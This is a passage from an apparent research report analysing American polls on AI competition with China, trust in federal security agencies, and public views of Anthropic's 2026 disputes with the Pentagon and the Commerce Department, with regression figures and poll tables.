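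*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll by the firm Public First that named China as the rival. It was published in May 2024, so it is older than most of the other polls here. Respondents could say that the US should develop AI rapidly to make sure it has the world's most powerful systems, or that it should develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. Forty-three percent chose rapid development, 35 percent chose responsible development, and 22 percent didn't know. Most of those who chose rapid development said it would be dangerous to let China or another country get ahead. The reasons for choosing responsible development were more varied. One older Republican man saw China as a threat but thought the US could deal with it better than with "AI amok".

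A month later the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, got a very different answer. TIME reported that 50 percent of the 1,040 people in its June 2024 poll wanted the US to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23 percent wanted the US to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The second option is close to Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, but its low score is weak evidence against that case. Under the first option, American restrictions would hold back every other country too, so respondents could choose caution without letting China get ahead. Public First's question is a harder test because it presented China's lead as the result of caution.

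More recent polls suggest that caution can also win majority support when the question mentions a downside for US competitiveness. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the US might cede its lead to China. The firm also found a majority for stricter rules in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive globally. Opinion may have shifted since Public First's poll, as concern about AI grew. The wording may also explain the difference, because "stricter rules" is a milder proposal than "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead".

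Other polls use wording that favors one answer. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage risks to the US, and 2 in 10 favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentioned no drawback to careful development. Blue Rose Research asked voters in March 2026 whether the government should put displaced workers first, even if that limited technology companies' profits, or help the companies outcompete the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Voters chose putting workers first by 58 percent to 20. Few people would choose the second option as worded, so the result reflects opinions about jobs more than opinions about China.

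A rating question avoids this problem, because respondents judge each goal on its own. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September 2026 how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. That last figure is close to Pew's 43 percent, which also combined "extremely" and "very." Respondents in the AP-NORC poll could call competition important without giving up another goal, but it still ranked behind the other goals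 in Fortune's account. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar order from a poll for a coalition of artists' groups, which has its own stake in AI rules.

These polls don't show that Americans reject a national project. Aschenbrenner argues that the government could be both faster than China and safer than a startup, but the polls present speed and safety as opposites. Voters who rank human control first might support a government laboratory if they thought it would keep better control of AI than a company would. No pollster seems to have offered that option.

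### What people want done about China

People who fear China's progress differ on how to respond to it. Of the responses they favor, public funding is the most favorable to a national project. The Daily BS's *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) reposted a February 2025 poll by I&I/TIPP in which a majority feared losing the lead to China and backed more government investment in AI. But when Public First asked about a list of policies the year before, more government funding for AI research was one of the few that more people called a bad idea (34 percent) than wanted immediately (22 percent). Republicans were especially likely to oppose it, although they are also the keenest on American leadership. They may have opposed it partly because the president in 2024 was a Democrat. If that wasn't a reason, the voters who care most about beating China are among the hardest to persuade to support a federal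 program.

Denying China the technology is more popular. In Public First's poll, 64 percent wanted an immediate ban on exporting advanced AI to hostile governments. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls, its widest partisan gap.

Cooperation with allies is also more popular than working alone. Gallup asked in 2025 how the US should advance its AI technology, and 42 percent chose a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent working independently. Even among Republicans, only 19 percent chose working independently. A secret national program could include allies, but its advocates usually present it as an American effort.

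Worry about China leads some people to favor a treaty rather than a crash program. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which participants reacted to messages about AI risk. Some conservative men objected that if the US regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A few focus groups can't show how common that view is.

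### Who worries about China and trusts the government

RAND's survey asked about both concern over China and trust in the government to "manage and operate" advanced AI, so the two can be compared. Besides rating the importance of US leadership, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI. Seventy-two percent answered 6 or higher, and 38 percent answered 10. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.56, so people who cared about one tended to care about the other, but neither rating closely predicted the other.

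The regression by Sargent and colleagues, with "none of the above" as its baseline, is a multinomial logistic regression, a method for choices among several answers that have no natural order. It fits one equation for each of the other answers:

ln(P(answer) ÷ P(none of the above)) = constant + b₁ × importance of monitoring + b₂ × importance of US leadership + b₃ × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

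The fraction on the left is the odds of choosing that answer over "none of the above", and ln is the natural logarithm. As with the coefficient for US leadership, e^b is the multiplier on the odds for each extra point. For the US government, b₃ is 0.135, and e^0.135 is about 1.14. So among people of the same age group, income band and sex who gave the same answers on monitoring and US leadership, someone one point more concerned about China has about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the government over "none of the above".

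Each additional point of concern is associated with 1.14 times the odds of choosing the government. If 30 out of 100 people choosing between these two answers pick the government, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 0.49, which corresponds to 33 people out of 100, a gain of three percentage points rather than 14. Over the whole scale, from 0 to 10, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.35, or nearly four.

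| Answer | Coefficient for concern about China | Change in odds per point | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.135 | +14% | Yes |
| Private firms | 0.108 | +11% | Yes |
| Foreign government | 0.113 | +12% | No |
| Public-private partnership | 0.044 | +4% | No |
| Multinational partnership | −0.046 | −4% | No |
| No oversight necessary | 0.000 | 0% | No |

Every equation has the same baseline, so subtracting one coefficient from another compares the two answers directly. The difference between the government and private firms is 0.135 − 0.108, or 0.027, which is about 3 percent per point. The significance levels that Sargent and colleagues report imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 for each coefficient, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The difference between the government and a multinational partnership is 0.181, or about 20 percent per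 point. People who worry about China thus lean toward American institutions over international ones, but they don't show the clear preference for the government over companies that an advocate of a national project needs.

### Would a message about China change minds?

The 0.135 coefficient does not show that making people more worried about China would make them trust the government more. The regression compares different people at one moment, and people who worry about China differ from others in ways the equation leaves out, such as party. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China a high priority for AI policy, and in spring 2025 they had more reason to trust a government led by Trump. Some of the coefficient may therefore reflect partisanship, which warnings about China would not change.

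RAND also found that people who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried about a Chinese lead, and inferred that the worry comes from broader views of China. A message about AI might not change those views. The 38 percent who rated their concern at 10 were also already at the top of the scale.

Only an experiment that gives the message to a random half of a sample can show what the message does. The closest one is old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. All their respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of three short news articles:

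- The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. They also said whether the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

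The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either answer. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. This suggests that it is easier to persuade people to oppose a race than to support one. But the comparison group had already read about an arms race worth billions of dollars, so the experiment measured only the effect of reading more of the China argument. Investment in military AI is also a much more familiar idea than a government AGI project, and respondents already weakly agreed with it on average.

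They also weakly agreed with cooperation. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted to arm against China were about as likely as anyone else to want to work with it.

Studies outside the US suggest that rivalry can change people's attitudes. Singer's doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), uses survey and natural experiments in the UK, Taiwan and Israel, and concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* found that Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after being reminded of the AI competition with the US or of American sanctions. The researchers thought nationalism was the likely reason.

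The same could happen in the United States, where politicians usually raise China as a reason to leave companies alone. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters an unattributed statement by David Sacks that the US must "do everything we can to help our companies win", mainly by cutting red tape. Thirty-five percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. Those figures measure how many people like the argument, not how many it persuades. An advocate of a national project would also have to change the argument from helping companies win to putting the government in charge.

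A pollster could fairly easily test directly whether competition with China raises support for a government project. They could tell a random half of respondents that China is racing to build AGI, then describe a government-run AGI program to everyone and compare support between the halves. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, each half would need about 1,570 people, or about 2,200 if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Verasight's poll. That is a somewhat larger sample than in most of the polls above.

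## How much do Americans trust the agencies that would run a secret project?

Americans are about evenly split on whether to trust the Defense Department and the NSA, and they lean toward distrusting the CIA. Trust differs widely by party. In early 2026, Republicans trusted all three agencies, while Democrats and independents distrusted them, but Democrats' and Republicans' views tend to reverse when the presidency changes parties. About two thirds of adults, including most Republicans, doubt that the government will regulate AI well. A limited search found no poll that asked whether people would trust a particular agency to build advanced AI in secret.

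### Trust in the agencies today

At least five agencies could take part in a classified AGI project. The Defense Department has the budget and the contractors, and the NSA already helps decide which frontier models the government tests. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The CIA would want the results, and the FBI would have to keep foreign spies out.

YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) covers all of these except the Energy Department. Between February 9 and 11, 1,063 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel rated 25 agencies from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy". They could also answer "neither" or "don't know". Net trust is the share who trust an agency minus the share who distrust it.

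| Agency | Trust | Distrust | Neither or don't know | Net trust | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 35% | 33% | 33% | +2 | −34 | −12 | +54 |
| NSA | 29% | 29% | 42% | 0 | −20 | −15 | +38 |
| FBI | 33% | 35% | 33% | −2 | −22 | −16 | +35 |
| CIA | 26% | 37% | 38% | −10 | −23 | −22 | +17 |

The last three columns show net trust within each group. YouGov rounds after subtracting, so the CIA's score is −10 although the rounded shares give −11.

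Only the CIA's overall score is clearly different from zero. The weights in this survey have a standard deviation of 0.778 around a mean of one, which implies a design effect of 1 + 0.778², or about 1.6, and an effective sample of about 660. For a net score, with p₁ the share who trust and p₂ the share who distrust, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n)

For the CIA, the margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.26 + 0.37 − 0.012) ÷ 660), or about ±6 points, so its true score probably lies between −16 and −4. The margins for the other three agencies are similar, and their true scores could easily be slightly positive or slightly negative. Scores for a single party have margins of roughly ±10 points, but the 88-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on the Defense Department is far too large to be due to chance.

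The CIA rates poorly even among people who might be expected to like it. Republicans rated it +17, much lower than the Defense Department, and people who voted for Trump in 2024 rated it only +2. The NSA had the highest share of people with no opinion, at 42 percent, even though it may have more influence over frontier AI than any other intelligence agency.

Americans trust at least one federal agency that runs big technical projects. NASA had net trust of +41 in the same survey, with +49 among Democrats and +43 among Republicans. NASA also works with large contractors and once raced a foreign rival, but it does most of its work in public. Its ratings show that both parties can trust a government technology program at the same time. One agency isn't enough to show that openness earns trust, though, especially since space telescopes also threaten nobody.

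Gallup and Pew Research Center also did not rate the Energy Department in their 2025 surveys of federal agencies, so none of the three surveys has a score for the closest institutional heir to the original Manhattan Project.

### Four different answers about the CIA

The CIA's ratings depend partly on what a poll asks. The Argument (2026), an online magazine, polled 1,516 registered voters in April and found that 45 percent had a favorable opinion of the CIA and 50 percent of the FBI. In a YouGov poll of adult citizens two months earlier, only 26 percent called the CIA trustworthy. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 19 points in two months. YouGov offered a neutral answer, which 28 percent chose for the CIA, and people can like an agency without being sure it is honest. Registered voters also differ somewhat from adult citizens as a whole.

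Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) asked how well each agency does its job. In September 2025, between 25 and 31 percent rated the CIA's work "excellent" or "good". Gallup counts the next answer down, "only fair", as negative, so the negative ratings include some people who think the CIA does an acceptable job.

The highest figure comes from the University of Texas at Austin's *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Nguyen and Busby), in which 62 percent of adults in 2024 thought the intelligence agencies as a group were necessary and played a vital role in protecting the country. People can believe this and still distrust the agencies, so an advocate of a secret project could accurately quote the 62 percent while an opponent quoted the 26 percent.

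### Trust from 2023 to 2026

No single survey tracks all the relevant agencies over these years, but several cover parts of the period. The Texas researchers had YouGov survey 1,000 adults each summer. In 2023, 58 percent called the intelligence agencies vital, and in 2024, 62 percent did. That increase may be chance, since its margin of error is about ±5 points, and the share has been steady since the study began. About one in five had no opinion or too little information to form one. Twelve percent called the agencies a threat to civil liberties in 2024, and 5 percent said the country no longer needed them.

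The Texas figures end before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Busby, Nguyen and Slick wrote in *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (January 2026) that results from their summer 2025 survey were still to come. In Gallup's polling, the CIA's job rating fell 10 points between September 2024 and September 2025, to the lowest Gallup has recorded. The Defense Department was rated much higher, with 48 percent calling its work excellent or good, and the FBI was in between.

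Trust in the intelligence agencies seems to have held roughly steady since then. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025) reports net trust of −10 for the CIA in late March 2025, the same as eleven months later. Net trust was about +3 for both the NSA and the FBI, and their declines to 0 and −2 are within the margin of error. It fell much further for two agencies that were constantly in the news, from +9 to −4 for the Department of Homeland Security and from −8 to −24 for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). People changed their minds about immigration agents after seeing what they did, but they see little of what the CIA does, which may be why its score barely moved.

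### What happens when the presidency changes hands

Republicans and Democrats each trust federal agencies more when their own party holds the presidency, so the overall average can stay steady while each party's views change a lot. *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 3,554 members of Pew's probability panel. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the Justice Department fell only from 43 to 39 percent in a year, but it rose 18 points among Republicans and fell 27 among Democrats. Views of the FBI, which is part of the department, shifted by a similar amount.

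| Survey and question | Republicans under Biden | Republicans under Trump | Democrats under Biden | Democrats under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slick and colleagues: intelligence agencies are effective in helping the president make sound foreign policy | 54% | 79% | 85% | 49% |
| Kiley and Cerda: favorable view of the Justice Department | 33% | 51% | 55% | 28% |
| Kiley and Cerda: favorable view of Homeland Security | 41% | 68% | 57% | 26% |
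| Partnership for Public Service: trust in the federal government | 10% | 42% | 39% | 31% |

The figures from Slick and colleagues compare 2024 with 2020, the last year of Trump's first term. The others compare 2024 with 2025. In the last row, the Democratic figures come from Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) and the Republican ones from E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds* (2025). The largest swing was on a Gallup question about how well the government handles international problems. Republicans' trust on this rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025, according to Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*.

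One explanation is that people who approve of the president extend that approval, out of loyalty, to everyone who works for him. Another is that the agencies themselves change, because a new president appoints new leaders and gives them new orders. The second explanation fits Homeland Security well, since a Democrat who turned against the department in 2025 could point to what its agents were doing.

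The public can see little of how well the CIA advises a president, yet Democrats and Republicans were about 30 points apart in rating that advice in both 2020 and 2024, and the party giving the higher rating switched between those years. Slick and colleagues conclude that respondents were probably rating the president. They also found that more than seven in ten people who approved of Biden called the intelligence agencies vital, compared with about half of those who disapproved of him. If this reading is right, partisanship has more influence where people have less information, and a classified project would give the public almost none.

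Republicans and Democrats rate some agencies about equally. In Pew's survey, 78 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats had a favorable view of the National Park Service, and ratings of the National Weather Service were similar. The agencies with wide party gaps include most of those that police, investigate or prosecute people. The swing isn't new, but Pew's telephone surveys through 2020 showed smaller gaps than its recent web surveys do. The change in method makes exact comparisons unreliable, though it probably can't explain gaps this large.

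Independents' trust stays low whichever party holds the presidency. Twenty percent trusted the federal government in 2025, compared with 19 percent the year before, and in YouGov's 2026 survey they gave negative scores to all four security agencies. There is also some evidence that views of federal agencies have worsened in both parties at once. Gallup compared its 2025 job ratings with those from 2019, when Trump was also president. Democrats were less positive about every agency rated in both years, and Republicans were more positive about only one, Homeland Security.

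Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A project that started then and lasted several years would continue under the new president who takes office in January 2029. If that president is a Democrat, many of the Republicans who trusted the Defense Department and the NSA to run the project would probably stop trusting them, and many Democrats would start, even if the agencies had done nothing differently.

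### Confidence in the government on AI

Party control also affects views of the government's competence on AI, but it explains less of them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares survey answers from 2024 and February 2026. Respondents said how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the shares with "not too much" confidence or none.

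| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubt about the government rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, the familiar partisan pattern. But even with their own president in office, 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In the same month, Republicans gave the Defense Department net trust of +54 and the NSA +38. Many Republicans therefore trust the security agencies but doubt that the government can handle AI. Some of the difference comes from Pew's question, which asked about regulation,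 because Republicans tend to be skeptical of regulation in general. Even so, it is a large assumption that people who trust the Pentagon are also confident in its handling of AI.

In Pew's survey, 67 percent doubted that the government would regulate effectively, and 59 percent doubted that companies would behave responsibly. Because the questions were about different tasks, these figures don't show that people trust the government less than companies. At least 26 percent must have doubted both (67 + 59 − 100).

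CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) supports Pew's result. In its YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, two thirds said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents doubted that it would, and Republicans were about evenly divided. People who doubted the government were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs, so some answers may reflect pessimism about AI more than distrust of any institution.

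Despite this pessimism, most adults want more regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, 65 percent of adults said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. If that figure and Pew's 67 percent both hold for the whole adult population, at least 32 percent want more regulation but have little confidence that the government will regulate well. They may think poor rules are better than none.

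*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative survey from 2023 that measured trust in the government, in AI companies and in the technology separately. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning advanced AI outright. People who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to support restrictions. To the extent that this still holds, some of the people who trust the government most trust it to hold AI back, and the government could lose their support if it started a crash program to build AGI.

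The Fox News poll from June 2026 points toward more tolerance of government. Voters were almost evenly divided over whether they feared big government or Big Tech more, while in 2019 far more of them had feared big government. Party control can't explain the change, because Trump was president both times. Republicans and independents were split in 2026, while very conservative voters still feared the government more by 11 points. But "big government" usually brings to mind taxes, spending and red tape, so a voter who fears it less than Big Tech may still object to a secret laboratory.

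### The 2018 survey of who should develop AI

Zhang and Dafoe have come closest to asking this question, in a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 adults that also tested messages about an arms race with China. They asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five institutions picked at random from a list of 15, so between about 600 and 730 people rated each one. In the table, "confident" combines "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence.

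| Institution | Confident | Not confident | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| Technology companies | 44% | 43% | 12% |
| NSA | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| FBI | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| CIA | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 57% | 14% |

The public had far more confidence in the military than in the civilian government, which suggests that a poll about "the government" understates how favorably people would react to a project under military command. Confidence in the intelligence agencies was only somewhat higher than in the civilian government, and lower than in technology companies. A classified project would probably involve both the military and the intelligence agencies, and the public's reaction could depend on which one was named in the announcement.

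The four security agencies ranked in the same order as in YouGov's trust survey eight years later, with the military first and the CIA last, although the CIA and FBI were practically tied in 2018. That makes the ranking more credible than the levels of trust, which are old. In 2018 most people had never used a chatbot, OpenAI was a nonprofit, and the survey's examples of AI included blocking spam and recommending films. Someone who trusted the military to develop that kind of software may feel differently about AGI.

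A limited search found no survey since 2023 that repeated the question with the same agencies. RAND and Fathom have asked about trust in institutions on AI more recently, but RAND offered only "the US government" and Fathom asked about federal agencies as a group, so neither survey can show whether the military has kept its lead.

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang and Dafoe used the same data to test whether confidence in institutions predicts support for developing AI. They found no such relationship for corporate, international or US government institutions. On a scale of support from −2 to 2, the coefficient for US government institutions was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. This surprised them, because studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology tend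 to accept it. The test was exploratory, meaning they hadn't planned it before collecting the data, and a null result from 2018 may not hold now that AI is a political issue. If it does hold, a popular agency wouldn't increase support for building AGI.

### Trust in an agency, in its AI and in its secret AI

A voter might believe that the CIA is good at discovering what hostile governments are planning, doubt that it knows how to train an AI system safely, and accept it training one only if somebody outside the agency could inspect it. The polls above measure the first of these judgments much better than the other two.

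People rate an agency differently on different tasks when pollsters ask about each one. In the 2024 Texas survey, 83 percent thought the intelligence agencies were effective at preventing terrorist attacks and 80 percent at discovering the plans of hostile governments. Only 48 percent thought they were effective at respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, with Democrats at 65 percent and Republicans at 41. Views on both security and privacy would matter for an AGI project run by the NSA, because it would compete with a foreign rival and give the agencies a powerful new tool for surveillance.

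The 2018 question about AI covered only part of trust. Zhang and Dafoe noted that it asked whether institutions would act in the public interest, and recommended that later surveys also measure competence, transparency and honesty. Competence matters for any AI project, and secrecy makes honesty much more important because the agency's own account may be the only one available.

Secrecy also removes people's usual way of correcting a mistaken judgment about an agency. In 2024, 40 percent of Americans got most of their information about intelligence from traditional news media, 25 percent from social media, and 18 percent from official websites, testimony and public statements. These sources would carry little about a classified program unless someone leaked it or the agency chose to discuss it.

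Americans don't agree on who should supervise a secret project on the public's behalf, a job usually assigned to Congress, the courts or the White House. When the Texas researchers asked in 2024 which institution was primarily responsible for monitoring the intelligence agencies, 28 percent chose the National Security Council, which is part of the White House, 22 percent Congress, 21 percent the agencies' own directors, 13 percent the courts, 11 percent the president and 6 percent the news media. Their choices also vary with which party is in control. During Trump's first term, Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to name the president, and Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to name Congress. If a poll promised that a secret project would have "strong oversight" without naming the overseer, respondents could each imagine the one they trust.

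## Whom did the public back when the US government and an AI company clashed in 2026?

In two disputes in 2026, more Americans backed the side that wanted to restrict AI than the side that wanted to use or release it. In February and March, more backed the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In June, more backed the government, which made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models over a security concern. Many people backed neither side. On one question about the June dispute, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with it to have an opinion.

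### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to the US military since June 2024, and says it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) explains that the company thought current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic also said that operational decisions were the military's job, not a company's.

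Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant broader access or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused. On February 27 Hegseth announced that he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Anthropic said the government had previously reserved for US adversaries. Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

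The courts have disagreed. In late August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). All the polls on this dispute were taken in its first weeks, before either ruling.

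### Who should control military use?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the earliest of these polls. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on February 25, two days before Hegseth's announcement. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53 percent would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Twenty-nine percent would require companies to give the military full access to ensure national security.

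The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,563 adult citizens from March 6 to 9 with a shorter question that mentioned neither weapons nor surveillance. Forty-four percent said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25 percent said the military should be able to use them "any way it wants". That phrase goes further than the Pentagon's demand, which was for any lawful use. But support for the military's side was only 4 points higher in ITIF's survey, which included a reason for that option, so the phrase probably didn't lower support much.

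Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters a similar question that also offered a compromise, then described the dispute and named the two sides. The table's last column covers everyone who chose neither side, including the 23 percent of Change Research's voters who wanted the company and the military to compromise.

| Poll | Choice | Company | Military | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | Companies may restrict use, or must give full access | 53% | 29% | 18% |
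| The Economist/YouGov, March | Companies may restrict use, or the military decides | 44% | 25% | 32% |
| Change Research, March | Company decides, military decides, or they compromise | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Change Research, March | Anthropic or Hegseth | 47% | 31% | 21% |

The company led the government by 16 to 25 points in each poll. Sponsorship is unlikely to explain this, because the result held in polls for a think tank, a news magazine and a polling firm working without a client.

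In early March, Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for the advocacy group ARI about what the government should do if an AI company refuses to supply its technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Forty-one percent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, 16 percent wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the country, and 12 percent wanted it to require the company to allow those uses. Thirty-one percent weren't sure. The answer options didn't include simply accepting the refusal, so the 41 percent probably includes both people who agreed with the company and people who wanted it to compromise.

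Most people knew little about the dispute when it began. In ITIF's survey, 56 percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and 12 percent had heard a lot. Among those aware of it, 50 percent called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary for national security. ITIF also gives figures of 47 and 29 percent for the same two answers without saying whom they cover. They probably cover all adults, since more people in that group had no opinion.

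ITIF's survey also found that 45 percent of respondents opposed the government using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, while 35 percent supported it. Republicans supported it by 54 percent to 29, and Democrats opposed it by 57 to 28.

### How far the parties split

Democrats and Republicans were much further apart in March than in ITIF's February survey, in which 58 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans would have let companies restrict the use of their technology. YouGov reported that in the March poll for The Economist, Democrats favored the companies by 64 percent to 10 and Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24. When Change Research named Anthropic and Hegseth, Democrats chose Anthropic by 78 to 4 and Republicans chose Hegseth by 62 to 14.

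Republicans may have moved toward the military after Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked Anthropic. They may also have been reacting to the wording of ITIF's question, which reminded them that the company's restrictions could cover domestic surveillance, something many Republicans dislike. No pollster asked the same question before and after February 27, so it isn't possible to separate the two explanations.

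Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that independents preferred Anthropic by 60 percent to 17, and voters from military families by 44 to 35. It also states that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures for Republicans contradict this. Some of the Trump voters who added comments argued that a company that accepts a defense contract should not dictate how the military uses what it bought. None of the questions in the table mentions this argument, and a question that included the contract might well have produced a better result for the Pentagon.

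### What people want the military to do with AI

Anthropic may have led partly because the uses it refused were unpopular. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best evidence on this, because its interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,397 adults and no advocacy group paid for it. In that poll, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Republicans supported it by 56 percent to 27, while Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20 and independents by 56 to 36.

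Opinion on surveillance depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Respondents split almost evenly when Quinnipiac used mild wording, but majorities objected when ITIF and ARI described something closer to what Anthropic had refused.

| Poll | Use of AI | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | The military uses AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 45% | 44% |
| ITIF | AI-powered mass surveillance: necessary for safety, or too dangerous | 30% | 54% |
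| ARI | The government continuously tracks citizens' communications and movements | 24% | 62% |

Quinnipiac's question did not specify whom the military would watch, so some respondents may have pictured a foreign army. Even on that question, Democrats were opposed, 60 percent to 30 percent, and Republicans were in favor, 61 percent to 23 percent.

Support for autonomous weapons depends on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent of Americans supported developing them and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent opposed. When ITIF offered the option of researching the weapons without deploying them, 49 percent chose it and 21 percent wanted to deploy them.

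Even people who accept AI weapons usually want a person in charge of them. Seventy-nine percent of ITIF's respondents, including 81 percent in each party, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In ARI's poll, 73 percent supported requiring a human operator's approval. Anthropic's position on weapons was therefore popular in both parties, although most Republicans sided with Hegseth against the company.

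### The June order

Anthropic's second dispute with the government concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models with the same underlying abilities. Fable has more safeguards and is for general use. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

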